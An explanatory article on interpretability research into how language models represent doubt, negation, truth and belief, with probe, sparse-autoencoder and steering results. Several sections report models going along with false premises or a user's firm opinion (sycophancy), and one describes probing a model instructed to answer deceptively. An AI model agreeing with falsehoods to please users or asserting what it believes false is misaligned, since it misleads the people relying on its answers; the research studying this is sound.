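# How language models internally represent doubt, negation and belief, and whether this predicts their rejection of false claims

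## What is being looked for inside the model, and how is it measured?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next fragment, picks one, adds it and repeats. Computing these probabilities takes billions of multiplications, and anyone with a copy of the model can record the intermediate results. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what those results represent. Part of it looks for signs that a model is unsure, that it has taken a "not" into account, or that it treats a sentence as true. Much of the practical interest is in false claims. A model can correct a falsehood in one conversation and go along with it in the next, and researchers want to know whether anything inside the model differs between the two cases.

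A model may reply differently to the same false claim depending on how a user presents it. The user can state the claim directly: "Chicago is in Canada." The user can also include it in a request as a false premise: "Write a packing list for my trip to Chicago, with a line on Canadian customs rules." Or the user can express it as a firm opinion: "I'm certain Chicago is in Canada, I've been there twice. Which country is it in?"

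In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 300 false claims, presenting each claim first alone and then inside a task request. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the claims when they appeared alone and 10.0% when they appeared inside a request. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 99.0% and 68.3%. An ordinary user would probably see smaller drops, because the requests included an instruction against unsolicited comments and each claim came in up to ten variants, which gave a model several chances to fail to correct it.

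Wording matters even without such an instruction. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) took 25 facts and varied only the way the prompt asserted a falsehood about each. Minerva-7B made 18 errors when the prompt presupposed the falsehood and between one and four under the other framings. Sycophantic agreement occurs when a model goes along with the user's firm opinion instead of giving the correct answer it would otherwise give. The user's conviction may matter less than the term "sycophantic" suggests, because *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models often shift towards an asserted answer whether or not the prompt presents it as the user's own belief.

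### Five things that are easy to confuse

A model's uncertainty is how widely it spreads its probability over the possible answers. *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures this for four-option multiple-choice questions as the entropy $H(p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \log p_i$. A model that gives one option 97% and the others 1% each has an entropy of about 0.17, while an even split gives the maximum, 1.39. Entropy does not depend on which option is correct.

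A sentence is negated if it contains "not" or an equivalent, whereas its truth depends on whether it matches the world. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) apply "truth" only to plain factual statements and exclude related ideas, such as whether an output follows instructions. If a model is told to answer incorrectly and writes that Paris is in Egypt, it has followed its instructions, but the sentence is still false.

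To assert a sentence is to put it forward as true. Belief is the hardest of the five to define. *Are language models rational?* (2024) describes it as an internal state whose standard of correctness is truth, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets out tests for such a state, including whether the model uses it. Belief here means the model's own belief. Tracking what other people believe is a separate skill, and *Belief in the Machine* (2024) tests facts, assertions, the user's beliefs and a third person's beliefs as different tasks. Lying is possible because a speaker can assert something without believing it. *Telling FIBS* (2026) accordingly defines a knowing falsehood as a statement that a model asserts while believing it false.

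Every pair of these comes apart somewhere:

| Pair | A case where they differ |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty, negation | "Chicago is not in Canada" has a "not", and a model can be sure of it |
| Uncertainty, truth | A model puts 97% on the wrong option |
| Uncertainty, assertion | A user insists on option B while the model's probabilities are evenly split |
| Uncertainty, belief | Two models are equally sure, one that Chicago is in Canada, the other that it is in the United States |
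| Negation, truth | "Chicago is not in the United States" is negated and false |
| Negation, assertion | "Isn't Chicago in Canada?" has a "not" and asserts nothing |
| Negation, belief | A model takes "Chicago is in Canada" to be false with no "not" anywhere in the text |
| Truth, assertion | A user states that Chicago is in Canada |
| Truth, belief | A model with old training data still has last year's champion as the holder of the title |
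| Assertion, belief | On instruction, a model writes that Paris is in Egypt |

The five are hard to measure separately because they tend to occur together in ordinary text. People mostly assert what is true, and models are mostly more confident about what they get right, so a method meant to detect one of the five can easily detect another instead.

### Activations and directions

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries. It then passes through a stack of layers, and the numbers that the model holds for one token at one layer are that token's activation. Each layer has two parts: attention, which carries information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the numbers at each position separately. Neither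 part overwrites what was there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, write the step for layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the total once attention has added its share. This running total is the residual stream. Because everything goes in by addition, a piece of information that an early layer wrote can stay legible many layers later, even if no later layer does anything with it.

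A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction in that space is a fixed list $\phi$ of the same length. Multiplying an activation $h$ by $\phi$ entry by entry and adding up the products gives $\phi^\top h$, which measures how far the activation extends along that direction. Most of this research starts from the hypothesis that many concepts have such a direction and that the sum measures how strongly the concept is present. Researchers look at directions because single entries often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The hypothesis has good support for some concepts, but Barez and colleagues also list representations that no single direction captures, so it needs to be tested for each concept.

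Researchers also have to choose where in the model to measure. Marks and Tegmark found that, for short statements, the activation at the closing full stop carries information about the whole sentence, so they took their measurements there.

### Probes, and an AUROC by hand

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. To build one for truth, a researcher runs the model on a few hundred statements labeled true or false, records one activation vector for each, and looks for a direction along which the true statements score higher than the false ones.

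The simplest recipe averages. With $\mu^+$ as the mean activation of the true statements and $\mu^-$ as the mean of the false ones, the difference-of-means probe is

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \theta^\top h.$$

A logistic probe instead learns a weight list $w$ and an offset $b$:

$$p(\text{true} \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training picks the $w$ and $b$ that minimise $-\sum_i [\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,]$, where $y_i$ is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one.

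Here is a toy case with invented activations of only two numbers each. Suppose the true training statements average $(3, 2)$ and the false ones $(1, 1)$. Then $\theta = (2, 1)$, and an activation $(a, b)$ scores $2a + b$. Six new statements come in:

| Statement | Label | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago is in the United States | true | (3, 2) | 8 |
| Toronto is in Canada | true | (3, 1) | 7 |
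| Toronto is not in Canada | false | (2, 1) | 5 |
| Chicago is not in Canada | true | (1, 2) | 4 |
| Chicago is in Canada | false | (1, 1) | 3 |
| Hanoi is in Poland | false | (0, 1) | 1 |

The usual summary measure is the AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Three true and three false statements make nine true-false pairs, and the true statement scores higher in eight of them. In the other pair, the true statement "Chicago is not in Canada" scores 4 and the false statement "Toronto is not in Canada" scores 5. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89.

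A single pooled AUROC can make a probe look like a decent truth detector while hiding that it fails on negated sentences. This probe's AUROC is 1 on the four sentences without a "not" but 0 on the two with one, where it scores the false sentence above the true one. It may be detecting something like whether the city and the country belong together, which matches the truth only when the sentence has no negation.

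Difference-of-means and logistic regression often sort statements about equally well but find different directions. If another feature's direction partly overlaps with the truth direction, logistic regression tilts $w$ to cancel the interference. This improves sorting, but $w$ may then no longer match the direction the model itself uses to represent truth. Marks and Tegmark tested this by shifting activations along each direction and measuring whether the model relabelled false statements as true. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model became as confident in the false statements as it is in true ones. With probes trained on sentences about cities, the difference-of-means direction scored 0.77 in LLaMA-2-13B and the logistic regression direction scored 0.13. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.58 and 0.55.

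### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what its maker went looking for. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels at all. It is a small separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few parts out of a large stock. In the notation of Patel and colleagues, it encodes an activation $x$ into a code $z$ and then decodes it:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

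In these equations $\sigma$ is a function that sets most entries to zero, such as one that blanks every negative number. The code is much longer than the activation: the published SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B turn 4,096 numbers into 32,768. Each entry of $z$ is the strength of one feature, and each feature has its own direction $d_i$ in $W_{\text{dec}}$. If only features 12 and 907 are on, with strengths 3 and 0.5, the rebuilt activation is $3d_{12} + 0.5d_{907}$ plus a constant. The standard training objective,

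$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

rewards a close copy and charges for every bit of feature strength, with $\lambda$ setting the price.

A sparse autoencoder produces thousands of numbered features without names. To name one, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly and have a language model write a description. To test the description, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses a judge model, which reads it and predicts which unseen passages will activate the feature. The score is the share of correct predictions. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) scored its descriptions on 100 passages per feature, half of which activated the feature, and processed 540 features for about 50 dollars.

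A good score of this kind means that the label describes when the feature fires. It doesn't show how the feature affects the output. Even a label that scores well can miss exceptions. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that doesn't fire on "short" because a more specific feature for that word fires instead. A "doubt" feature could have similar gaps. Also, two SAEs that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half of their features.

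### Changing the activations

Probes and SAEs only detect information inside the model. To learn whether the model uses that information, researchers have to change the computation and see what happens to the output.

Steering adds a direction $v$ to the model's activations $h$ while it runs, giving $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$. The size of $\alpha$ sets the strength, and its sign determines whether steering increases or decreases what the direction represents. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) averaged the difference in activations over 150 pairs of sentences that differed only by a "not". Adding this average difference while a model translated an affirmative sentence usually produced a negated translation.

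Ablation removes part of a model's internal activity to test whether the output depends on it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) ablates a set $S$ of SAE features with strengths $f_i$ by subtracting their contribution, $\tilde{h} = h - \sum_{i \in S} f_i d_i$, and letting the model continue its computation from $\tilde{h}$. A change in the output is evidence that the features mattered, but an unchanged output is weaker evidence that they didn't, because models often hold the same information in several places.

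Patching copies an activation from one run into another. Marks and Tegmark ran a model on a prompt that ended with a statement placing Toronto in Canada and saved every activation. They then ran it on the same prompt with Chicago in place of Toronto, swapped in one saved activation at a time, and recorded how far the model's answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". The difference between the two answers arises at the positions where the swap moved the answer most. Patching also works on single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) started from prompts on which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct always agreed with a misleading opinion. Copying in the outputs of four heads from runs without the opinion cut the rate of agreement from 100% to 13.5%.

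### Decoding, predicting, causing

Much of the disagreement over "models know when a claim is false" comes from running together three claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that an outside observer can decode falsity from the model's activations. A probe that correctly sorts new statements as true or false is enough to show this, given suitable controls. However, *Before the Choice* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that probes can score highly on properties a model does not need for its task.

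A different hypothesis is that an internal signal predicts whether the model will reject a false claim, meaning correct, deny or challenge it. Testing this requires labels taken from the model's own replies. Suppose a model rejects 60 of 100 false claims and accepts the other 40. A truth probe could score all 100 below every true claim, which gives it an AUROC of 1 for decoding truth. Yet those scores might not distinguish the 60 rejected claims from the 40 accepted ones any better than chance, which would be an AUROC of 0.5 for predicting rejection.

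An internal signal can also appear to predict rejection very well when it only detects whether a claim is embedded in a task request. On the GPT-5.1 figures from Chen and colleagues, a rule that predicts a correction for every bare claim and none for any embedded claim would be correct about 93% of the time. To show that a signal tracks more than framing, it has to separate rejected from accepted claims within one framing.

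Only an intervention can support the third claim, that the signal causes the rejection. Tiwari and colleagues studied a working truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open Google model, which they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They found that most of what the probe read had little to do with the model's answer. They ranked SAE features in two ways: by how closely each aligned with the probe, and by how sensitive the answer was to it. The top features on the two lists overlapped by only about 12%. Ablating features at the top of both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Ablating features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. On held-out statements the gap was narrower, with 12% flipped by the shared features and 8.5% by the probe-only features.

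The direction of the flips matters as much as their number. Of 90 flips in one batch, 86 went from "True" to "False", and accuracy did not improve. A signal like that would make a model reject more true claims as well as more false ones. An experiment on rejection therefore needs to include both kinds of claim, so that researchers can distinguish an ability to tell true from false from a general tendency to reject claims.

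A feature can also predict a model's behaviour without causing it. Patel and colleagues found SAE features that were reliably more active when Llama-3.1-8B was about to answer wrongly. They switched off 137 of these features one at a time, and accuracy changed by 0.03 percentage points on average. Conversely, pushing a model's activations hard enough along a direction may change its replies through a mechanism it does not normally use. The direction then has a causal effect but explains little about the model's ordinary behaviour.

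### Four controls

Shuffled labels help detect a probe that scores well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, give the same probe a task with random labels, which it can only learn by memorising. The difference between its real score and this control score is its selectivity. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), probes for the colour of an object had the right answer among their top ten guesses at least 82% of the time in each of six models. The control probes did as well or better in all six. There were only about eight colours, so a probe could do well by learning which colours came up.

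A second check is to see how well a classifier can do without the model's activations. A bag-of-words classifier uses only which words a question contains, ignoring their order. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) trained probes to tell answerable from unanswerable questions and reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99 on the SelfAware benchmark. A bag-of-words classifier reached 0.87, because the two kinds of question came from different sources and used different vocabulary. On CREPE, where all the questions came from users of one Reddit forum and some rested on false premises, the bag-of-words classifier fell to 0.59 and the logistic probes to between 0.69 and 0.73. Although the probes scored lower on CREPE, that result is better evidence that they detect more than vocabulary.

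The corresponding control for interventions is a random direction of the same size. Any large enough change to a model's internal state can disrupt its output, so a steering result is weak evidence unless a random change fails to produce the same effect. In the negation experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, random directions typically reversed the meaning of 0% of the sentences.

Held-out datasets are the most demanding of the four. The test set should differ from the training set in topic and form, not just contain new statements of the same type. Marks and Tegmark, for example, train on comparisons of numbers and test on Spanish vocabulary. They also trained a probe on text that was merely likely or unlikely. It did well where true sentences were also the probable ones, and worse than chance on some sets where they were not. Comparison with such a probe can show that a truth probe measures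 more than plausibility. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes the general point with a probe that could have learned either the truth or the answer that the prompt prescribed. The two always matched in its training data and in the usual validation set. Only cases where they differ can show which one the probe learned. For truth and plausibility, the easiest way to make such a case is to put a "not" in the sentence.

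## How do language models represent negation?

Languages mark negation in different ways. English puts "not" after "is" or "will", French puts "ne" before the verb and "pas" after it, and Vietnamese and Chinese put a particle before the verb. A model that translates between them has to preserve the meaning. Nguyen and colleagues used translation to find out whether models use the same representation of negation across languages.

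They had GPT-5.4-mini generate 350 pairs of short sentences in each of the four languages. The sentences in a pair differ only in polarity, like "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". From 150 of the pairs they computed a negation direction for each language:

$$d = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{i=1}^{150}\left(h^{\text{neg}}_i - h^{\text{pos}}_i\right)$$

Here $h^{\text{neg}}_i$ and $h^{\text{pos}}_i$ are the activations at one layer for the negated and affirmative sentences of pair $i$. Both are read at the same position, either the verb or the end of the sentence. The subtraction removes most of what the two sentences share, such as the chapter and the evening, and averaging reduces the effect of quirks in individual pairs. The test sentences use different verbs and adjectives from these 150 pairs, so the direction can't succeed by encoding particular words.

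Six open models (three sizes of Gemma 3, two Qwen models and Llama-3.1-8B) then translated new sentences. The researchers steered at a single layer and only on the source sentence, adding a multiple of $d$ to insert a negation or subtracting it to remove one. They counted a flip only if the translation reversed polarity, stayed in the requested language, didn't collapse into repetition and kept the rest of the content.

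| Direction used | Tested on | Negation added | Negation removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same language | Four languages, six models | 60–99% | 74.5–100% |
| English | Four languages, six models | 48–100% | 77–99% |
| Random, same length | Four languages, six models | 0% | 0–8% |
| English | Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, three models | 85.6–100% | 88–99% |
| English | Natural sentences in the first four languages, three models | 58.4–95.4% | 65–99.5% |

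Random directions sometimes made a model drop a "not" but never made it insert one, so successful additions are slightly better evidence than successful removals. However, the random directions' 8% removal rate is far below that of any real direction.

The natural sentences came from FLORES-200, a standard translation test set, and are longer and messier than the generated pairs. Both of the lowest figures in the last row come from Llama-3.1-8B on Vietnamese. The rates in that row may be a few points too high because a language model judged the flips. When human annotators checked 1,728 of its judgments for one Gemma model, they rejected 106 flips that it had accepted.

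The directions from different languages partly overlap. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.48 to 0.82. For the two larger Gemma models, this range excludes a single entry of the activation that made up 84% to 93% of the direction's squared length. With that entry included, the average similarity was about 0.96. Setting it to zero lowered the average to 0.64 in one model and 0.67 in the other but hardly changed the flip rates, so the entry had little to do with negation.

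The direction also affects negation expressed without the word "not". In 44 cases, models had translated a negated Chinese sentence with a word like "unwilling" instead of an explicit "not". Subtracting the direction reversed the meaning in 30 of them, for example by turning "unwilling" into "want".

### A single feature can be enough

A direction averaged over 150 pairs could be a blend of many smaller signals, so Nguyen and colleagues looked for a simpler one in published SAEs for three of the models. They ranked the features by how much more active each was on negated sentences than on affirmative ones, tested the top-ranked ones individually on English, and kept one per model. They then steered each model with its feature's direction alone, scaled to match the strength of the earlier interventions.

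| Model | Feature | Fires on | Flip rates, adding and removing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Layer 4, no. 331 | The negation marker | 91–97% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Layer 10, no. 43677 | The marker and words in the negated context | 93–99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Layer 13, no. 12611 | Words in the negated context | 57–92% |

In "He is not happy with the price", a feature of the Gemma type responds to "not", and one of the Llama type responds to a word like "happy". The Llama feature fired less often on Vietnamese, which may explain why removal worked only 57% of the time in that language. All three features still worked in the four additional languages and on natural sentences. Steering one feature is therefore enough to flip the polarity, but steering, unlike ablation, does not show whether the model needs that feature without intervention.

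Ordinary sentences are also an imperfect test because a model may have learned in training to associate penguins with not flying. *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*, a 2026 workshop paper by Tariq, Cong and colleagues, avoided this problem by using invented words that a model can't have learned anything about. The team started with GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, which scored close to chance on artificial logic tasks and relied on which words were present. They then moved to Gemma-2-27B and found a small set of features at layer 10 that they could use to invert the model's logical state. These features responded to "no", "never", "fail" and the prefix "un-", a wider range than the explicit markers in the translation experiments.

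Tariq and colleagues also report that ablating features in early layers weakened the later representations by about 40%. This figure measures a change in the model's internal activity, not the share of answers that changed. GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-27B differ in training as well as size, so comparing them doesn't show how large a model must be to represent negation abstractly.

### Why models that register "not" still answer wrongly

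The models in the translation experiments preserved polarity almost perfectly without intervention. They do much worse when they have to use a negation to work out an answer.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave six open models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and compared the scores of two possible next words. Without the negation, the models gave the right word the higher score 92% to 97% of the time. With it, they did so only 45% to 58% of the time, and one typical error was scoring "bird" higher for an animal that cannot fly. But adding the negation shifted the scores towards the right word in 95% to 98% of the pairs. For example, a model might favour "frog" over "mammal" by nine to one without the "not" and by two to one with it, which means it has responded to the negation but still favours the wrong word.

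By layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers could tell almost perfectly from the activation at a word whether "not" came before it. This is consistent with the Llama feature above, which fires on words in a negated context. Around layer 14, attention carries the information to the last position of the prompt, where the model chooses its next word. To see what arrives there, the researchers converted the attention output directly into scores for vocabulary words, a technique known as the logit lens. The highest-scoring words included "solid" for "not gas" and "America" for "not in Asia".

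The model could in principle handle negation by representing the opposite concept or by suppressing the negated one. Zhou and colleagues found signs of the first in more than 80% of their examples and of the second in more than 30%. An example counted if one fitting word appeared among the top or bottom ten at any of nine layers. Because this criterion is lenient, the gap between the two percentages is more informative than either one alone.

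Later attention layers then counteract the negation by promoting words that usually go with the negated concept, such as "frog" after "amphibian". When the researchers blocked these layers from drawing information from the rest of the prompt, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% for Llama and from 45.2% to 65.9% for Mistral-7B. These results use the best starting layer for each model, so they somewhat overstate the gains. About a third of the answers were still wrong.

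Newer commercial models fail in a similar way. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted a negation into questions that models had answered correctly, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" The eight models tested gave the same answer as before in 37% to 71% of cases, with about 40% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Few people would ask such a question, so a model might reasonably treat the "not" as a mistake.

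The internal evidence makes it less likely that this explanation is complete. In Gemma-3-12B, the negation shifted the activation at the last prompt token in much the same direction across questions, and subtracting this shift restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of the cases where the model had changed it. The same process occurred more weakly when the model kept its original answer. For example, one attention head normally helps the model retrieve "Madrid" by attending to words like "Spain". The negation cut the head's attention to those words from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it didn't. Models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it.

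Yoon and colleagues report that certain neurons promote the same stock alternatives within a category, such as "Paris" among cities, largely regardless of which answer the question excludes. These alternatives depend less on the question than the opposites that Zhou and colleagues found, possibly because "not a gas" leaves few options while "not the capital of Spain" leaves thousands. In both accounts, the negation first merges with nearby words and reaches the last position later. *How Language Models Compute Negation* (2026) describes the same route in Gemma-3 and Qwen3 models. A researcher who detects a "not" in a model's activations therefore can't assume that the answer will respect it.

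### Negation in the text and denial in the reply

All of these experiments concern a negation in the text that the model reads. Rejecting a false claim is a matter of what the model is about to write, and four short claims are enough to separate the two:

| Claim | Contains "not" | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Toronto is in Canada | No | Accept |
| Chicago is in Canada | No | Reject |
| Chicago is not in Canada | Yes | Accept |
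| Toronto is not in Canada | Yes | Reject |

A feature that detected every "not" perfectly would have an AUROC of 0.5 for predicting the correct rejections here, because "not" appears in half of the claims to reject and half of the claims to accept. A denial signal would have to be active on the second and fourth claims and inactive on the others.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found something closer to a denial signal while studying whether models can detect changes to their own activations. The researchers added the direction for a concept such as "bread" to the activations of Gemma-3-27B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. It said yes in about 38% of trials with an injection and in none without one. The researchers then selected the 200 features that most strongly favoured "No" over "Yes" at the last token before the reply. These features came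 from transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but are trained to approximate what an MLP computes.

Many of these "gate" features are most active when there is no injection, and an injection makes them less active. Resetting them to their no-injection levels cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the lower levels into runs without an injection made the model report an injection in up to 25.1% of trials. Features that favoured "Yes" had no comparable effect. The model seems to answer "No" by default when asked about an injection, and "Yes" when something suppresses that default.

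The top-ranked gate, feature 9959 at layer 45, has the machine-written label "tokens preceding emphatic 'no' responses". The passages that activate it most include "can't say no", "oh no" and shop pages where a customer's question gets the answer "No". Another gate, at layer 50, fires before the "no" in "look no further" and "to no avail", which are not denials. Some gates may therefore track the upcoming word "no" more than denial itself. Yet a model can correct a falsehood without using that word, for instance by replying that Chicago is in Illinois.

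The researchers hypothesize that, without an injection, active gates correspond to "a more negative or uncertain internal state". Their interventions show that the gates help produce a "No" to one unusual question, but the researchers didn't test whether the same features track doubt or respond to false claims.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* recounts an earlier experiment in which Victor Godet injected a concept into Mistral-22B. The injection pushed the model's answers towards "Yes" by a similar amount on a question about injected thoughts and on control questions, such as whether it believed that 1+1=3. A change in how often a model says "No" is therefore poor evidence that an intervention has affected its judgement of what is true, since a disturbance unrelated to arithmetic can weaken a "No" to a false sum.

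The translation results are even less relevant to how models reject falsehoods. A model can translate "Chicago is in Canada" without assessing whether it is true, and the negation direction can reverse the translation's meaning without any such assessment. Nguyen and colleagues leave other tasks to future work. It is also unclear how their intervention would affect a model that was judging the claim. Adding negation to the tokens of "Chicago is in Canada" might make the model treat the sentence as "Chicago is not in Canada" and agree with it. The four claims in the table could test this. If the direction only changes the polarity of what the model reads, adding it to the two affirmative claims should make the model reject the true one and accept the false one. If it drives rejection in general, the model should reject both.

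## Do language models represent whether a statement is true?

To judge whether the sentence "Chicago is in Canada" is true, a model has to compare it with facts it learned in training. It can translate or negate the sentence without making that comparison. Since 2022, researchers have looked for a "truth direction", a direction in activation space that represents the result of the comparison.

### A search without labels

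In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues looked for such a direction without telling the probe which statements were true. People can only label questions they can answer, and a model's own replies are a poor substitute because training can teach it to repeat common misconceptions or to write whatever its human raters find convincing. The team instead relied on the fact that "Yes" and "No" can't both be the correct answer to a question. Few other things that a model represents should follow that rule.

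Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), writes out each question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No", and records an activation for each version. One version is true and the other false, but the two also differ in their last word. To remove that difference, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation and does the same for "No". A linear probe then turns the two activations into $p^+$ and $p^-$, its probabilities that the "Yes" version and the "No" version are true. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average over all questions of

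$$L = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could satisfy this term by always giving 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero. Suppose the question is "Are cats mammals?" and the probe gives 0.9 to the "Yes" version and 0.2 to the "No" version. The loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If the probe gave 0.5 to both, the loss would be 0.25, and if it gave 0.9 to both, the loss would be 1.45. For its final answer, CCS averages $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$. The average here is 0.85, which counts as a "yes".

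Across ten datasets and five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for any bias towards one answer. (The average excludes a sixth model because it had been trained on most of the datasets.) A logistic probe with access to the labels reached 83.7%, so the activations held a good deal of information that CCS missed.

Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most models were robust to this, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS, applied to the same model's activations, went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was early evidence that a model's activations can separate right answers from wrong ones even when its output becomes less accurate, although it comes from one model.

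However, the loss doesn't refer to truth, so any property that one version of each question has and the other lacks could satisfy it just as well. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, which is the wording. CCS then relies on knowledge being the next most prominent difference, which it may not be. CCS also doesn't identify which end of its direction means "true". The team used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy, so no probe could score below 50%.

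### Probes that fail on "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, returned to labelled data, using 6,084 statements on six topics, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat" (false). Their probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers, which can learn patterns that no single direction captures. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) reports that Azaria and Mitchell trained the probe at five depths of OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, each time using five topics for training and the sixth for testing. A probe that only recognised facts about its training topics would fail this test.

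In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the experiment with a larger model, LLaMA-30B. Accuracy on the held-out topics ranged from 69% to 97%, though the highest figures came from a set of capitals that overlapped with the training data. They then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the range over three layers.

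| Topic | Affirmative statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after wider training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score 50%. An accuracy of 37% means the probe had learned a pattern that tended to give the wrong answer when a statement contained "not". The wider training added the affirmative version of every test statement and the negated statements from the other topic, but the probes still did only a little better than guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training sentences but not in slightly different ones.

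Marks and Tegmark took up this objection later in 2023. They built datasets of simple statements about facts that models had very likely learned. Each statement about cities or Spanish words had a negated version, and "larger than" comparisons had "smaller than" versions. Other datasets joined two statements with "and" or "or". They also tested on three messier datasets from earlier research.

The negated sets also separate truth from plausibility. In LLaMA-2-70B, a statement's truth and the probability the model assigned to its text correlated at 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for Spanish words, but at −0.63 and −0.89 for the negated versions. The model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in", even though "France" makes the sentence false. A probe that tracked plausibility would therefore reverse its labels on negated sentences, much as Levinstein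 and Herrmann's probes did.

Plots of activations in the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B showed that the direction from false to true statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions became perpendicular in later layers and then aligned. Marks and Tegmark suggested that the activations reflect two features, truth and something like close association. A city and its country are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains a "not".

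If so, training on both kinds of sentence should help, because association would then no longer predict the label. It did, mostly on negated Spanish statements. More surprisingly, in the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons correctly classified over 95% of affirmative Spanish statements.

The mixed training set also produced a direction with more influence on the model's answers. In the earlier test, which tried to make a model relabel false statements as true, adding negated statements about cities to the training set raised the score of the difference-of-means direction (Marks and Tegmark's "mass-mean probe") from 0.77 to 0.85 in LLaMA-2-13B and from 0.58 to 0.81 in the 70B model.

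A control experiment complicates this, because the direction from their probe for likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.68 even though that probe was a poor truth detector. Marks and Tegmark suggest this may be because the interventions used affirmative Spanish statements, for which truth and probability almost coincide. A stricter test would use the negated statements, where making a text seem more plausible should push the model's answer away from the truth.

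### A general direction and one that reverses

These results left open whether models have one truth direction or several narrow ones, perhaps one for each type of sentence. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that two directions are enough. They approximate the activation $h$ of a statement as

$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau s\, t_P.$$

Here $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $s$ is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. (The original notation for $s$ is $p$.) The average activation for the topic, $\mu$, is computed separately for affirmative and negated statements. True statements always lie on the same side along the general truth direction $t_G$, but their side along the polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ depends on whether they are affirmative or negated.

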